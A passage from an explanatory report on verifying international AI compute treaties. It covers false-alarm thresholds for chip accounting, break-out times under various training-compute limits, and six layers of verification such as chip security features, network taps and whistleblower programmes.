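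A party might also commit several small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties for such cases. These would deter a party that relies on ambiguity, but would sometimes punish an honest party for bad record-keeping.

### False alarms

The verifier's alarm level is the size of gap at which it opens an inquiry. This level determines how often the verifier investigates honest parties and misses dishonest ones. Suppose 30 honest parties each undergo four checks a year, with the same standard error of 25,000 chips. The right-hand column shows the probability that a single check would raise the alarm at a different party that was hiding 60,000 chips.

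| Alarm level | Gap in chips | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a hidden stock of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 standard errors | About 41,000 | 6 | 77% |
| 2.4 standard errors | 60,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 standard errors | 75,000 | 1 every six years | 27% |

The verifier should need little evidence to ask questions but much more to refer a case, because six unnecessary queries a year would be a nuisance, whereas six unnecessary sanctions could destroy the agreement. More precise accounts would help with both decisions, since halving the standard error would raise a gap of 60,000 from 2.4 to 4.8 standard errors.

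Misreading a party's behaviour can do far more harm than a statistical false alarm. During the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Harack and colleagues cite research attributing this partly to fear that inspections would expose his security apparatus to foreign enemies. Many governments took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had banned weapons. After the US-led invasion of 2003, investigators found no stockpiles. The inspectors' suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had deceived them before 1991. But a state with military secrets may obstruct inspectors whether or not it is cheating.

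### How small a hidden stock can matter

Whether 60,000 hidden chips are dangerous depends on what the agreement forbids and how quickly the chips could do it. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a strict limit on the computation in one training run. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft agreement, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 60,000 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The table below shows how long they would take to reach each limit, with the times for one site with 1,000 chips in the last column.

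| Strict limit | Proposal | Time for 60,000 H100s | Time for 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | MIRI's draft | 12 hours | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 5 days | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 16 months | 80 years |

Nuclear experts use a similar measure, *break-out time*, for how long a state would need to make a weapon, and it influences how often inspectors have to check. Under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, a 60-day inquiry could end long before the hidden chips exceeded the limit. Under a limit of 10²⁴, they could exceed it overnight, before the party had replied to the first query. Investigating discrepancies would then help to punish violations, and perhaps deter them, but not to prevent them.

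These times will shorten as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years 7,500 chips could achieve what 60,000 can today. That many chips would shift the accounts by less than a third of a standard error, and would be below the 10,000 at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

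Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They think verifiers should monitor the most advanced models so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire those capabilities. If the defences needed more time, states could also limit chip production and perhaps expensive experiments on new algorithms, though these limits would be costly.

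### Six layers and a few years of work

Baker and colleagues make the fullest optimistic case. They describe six *layers* of verification, each a set of similar methods that could, if it worked fully, check compliance with a whole agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that the verifier may not trust |
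| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare traffic between chips with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and other sensors estimate total work, and a secure cluster reruns samples of declared jobs | Both sides must trust the secure cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
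| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted messages | Other governments may be unable to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, which is encouraging because they looked for ways states could cheat. But they expect states could circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner.

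Whistleblowing can be effective because so many people are involved. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it is only 25 per cent. Independence is a poor assumption here too, because a state that threatened informants' families would discourage all 287 people at once. The threat might also make them less candid in interviews, so the three personnel layers could fail together.

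Harack and colleagues find that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computation in data centres, but could probably do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. A crash programme might cover a small number of important data centres in about a year. More robust systems that covered more compute would take one to three years.

Under the plan, each data centre would produce cryptographic fingerprints of its work, using either security features already in some chips or new devices in the network. The party being checked would later submit the matching data to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Programs there would test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result.

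The finding is more impressive because Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. However, the plan needs a neutral data centre that both sides trust and hardware that can withstand attack by a state with physical access to it, and neither exists yet. The timetable also starts only when governments want the system enough to build it.

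The research effort has been small so far. Baker and colleagues report that one funder granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on chip-monitoring devices, enough to buy about 140 H100s at $30,000 each. They expected a further $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Scher and Thiergart think the great majority of the mechanisms they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. They are still hopeful because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology, but states would need the political will to accept much more intrusive inspections.

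Taps and sensors also monitor only the hardware they are attached to. If they worked perfectly at all 20 of the invented party's declared sites, they could rule out secret training there. The chance that the party had 60,000 chips somewhere else would still be about 29 per cent. To lower that chance, the verifier would need better accounts, searches that could find small sites, or someone willing to talk.
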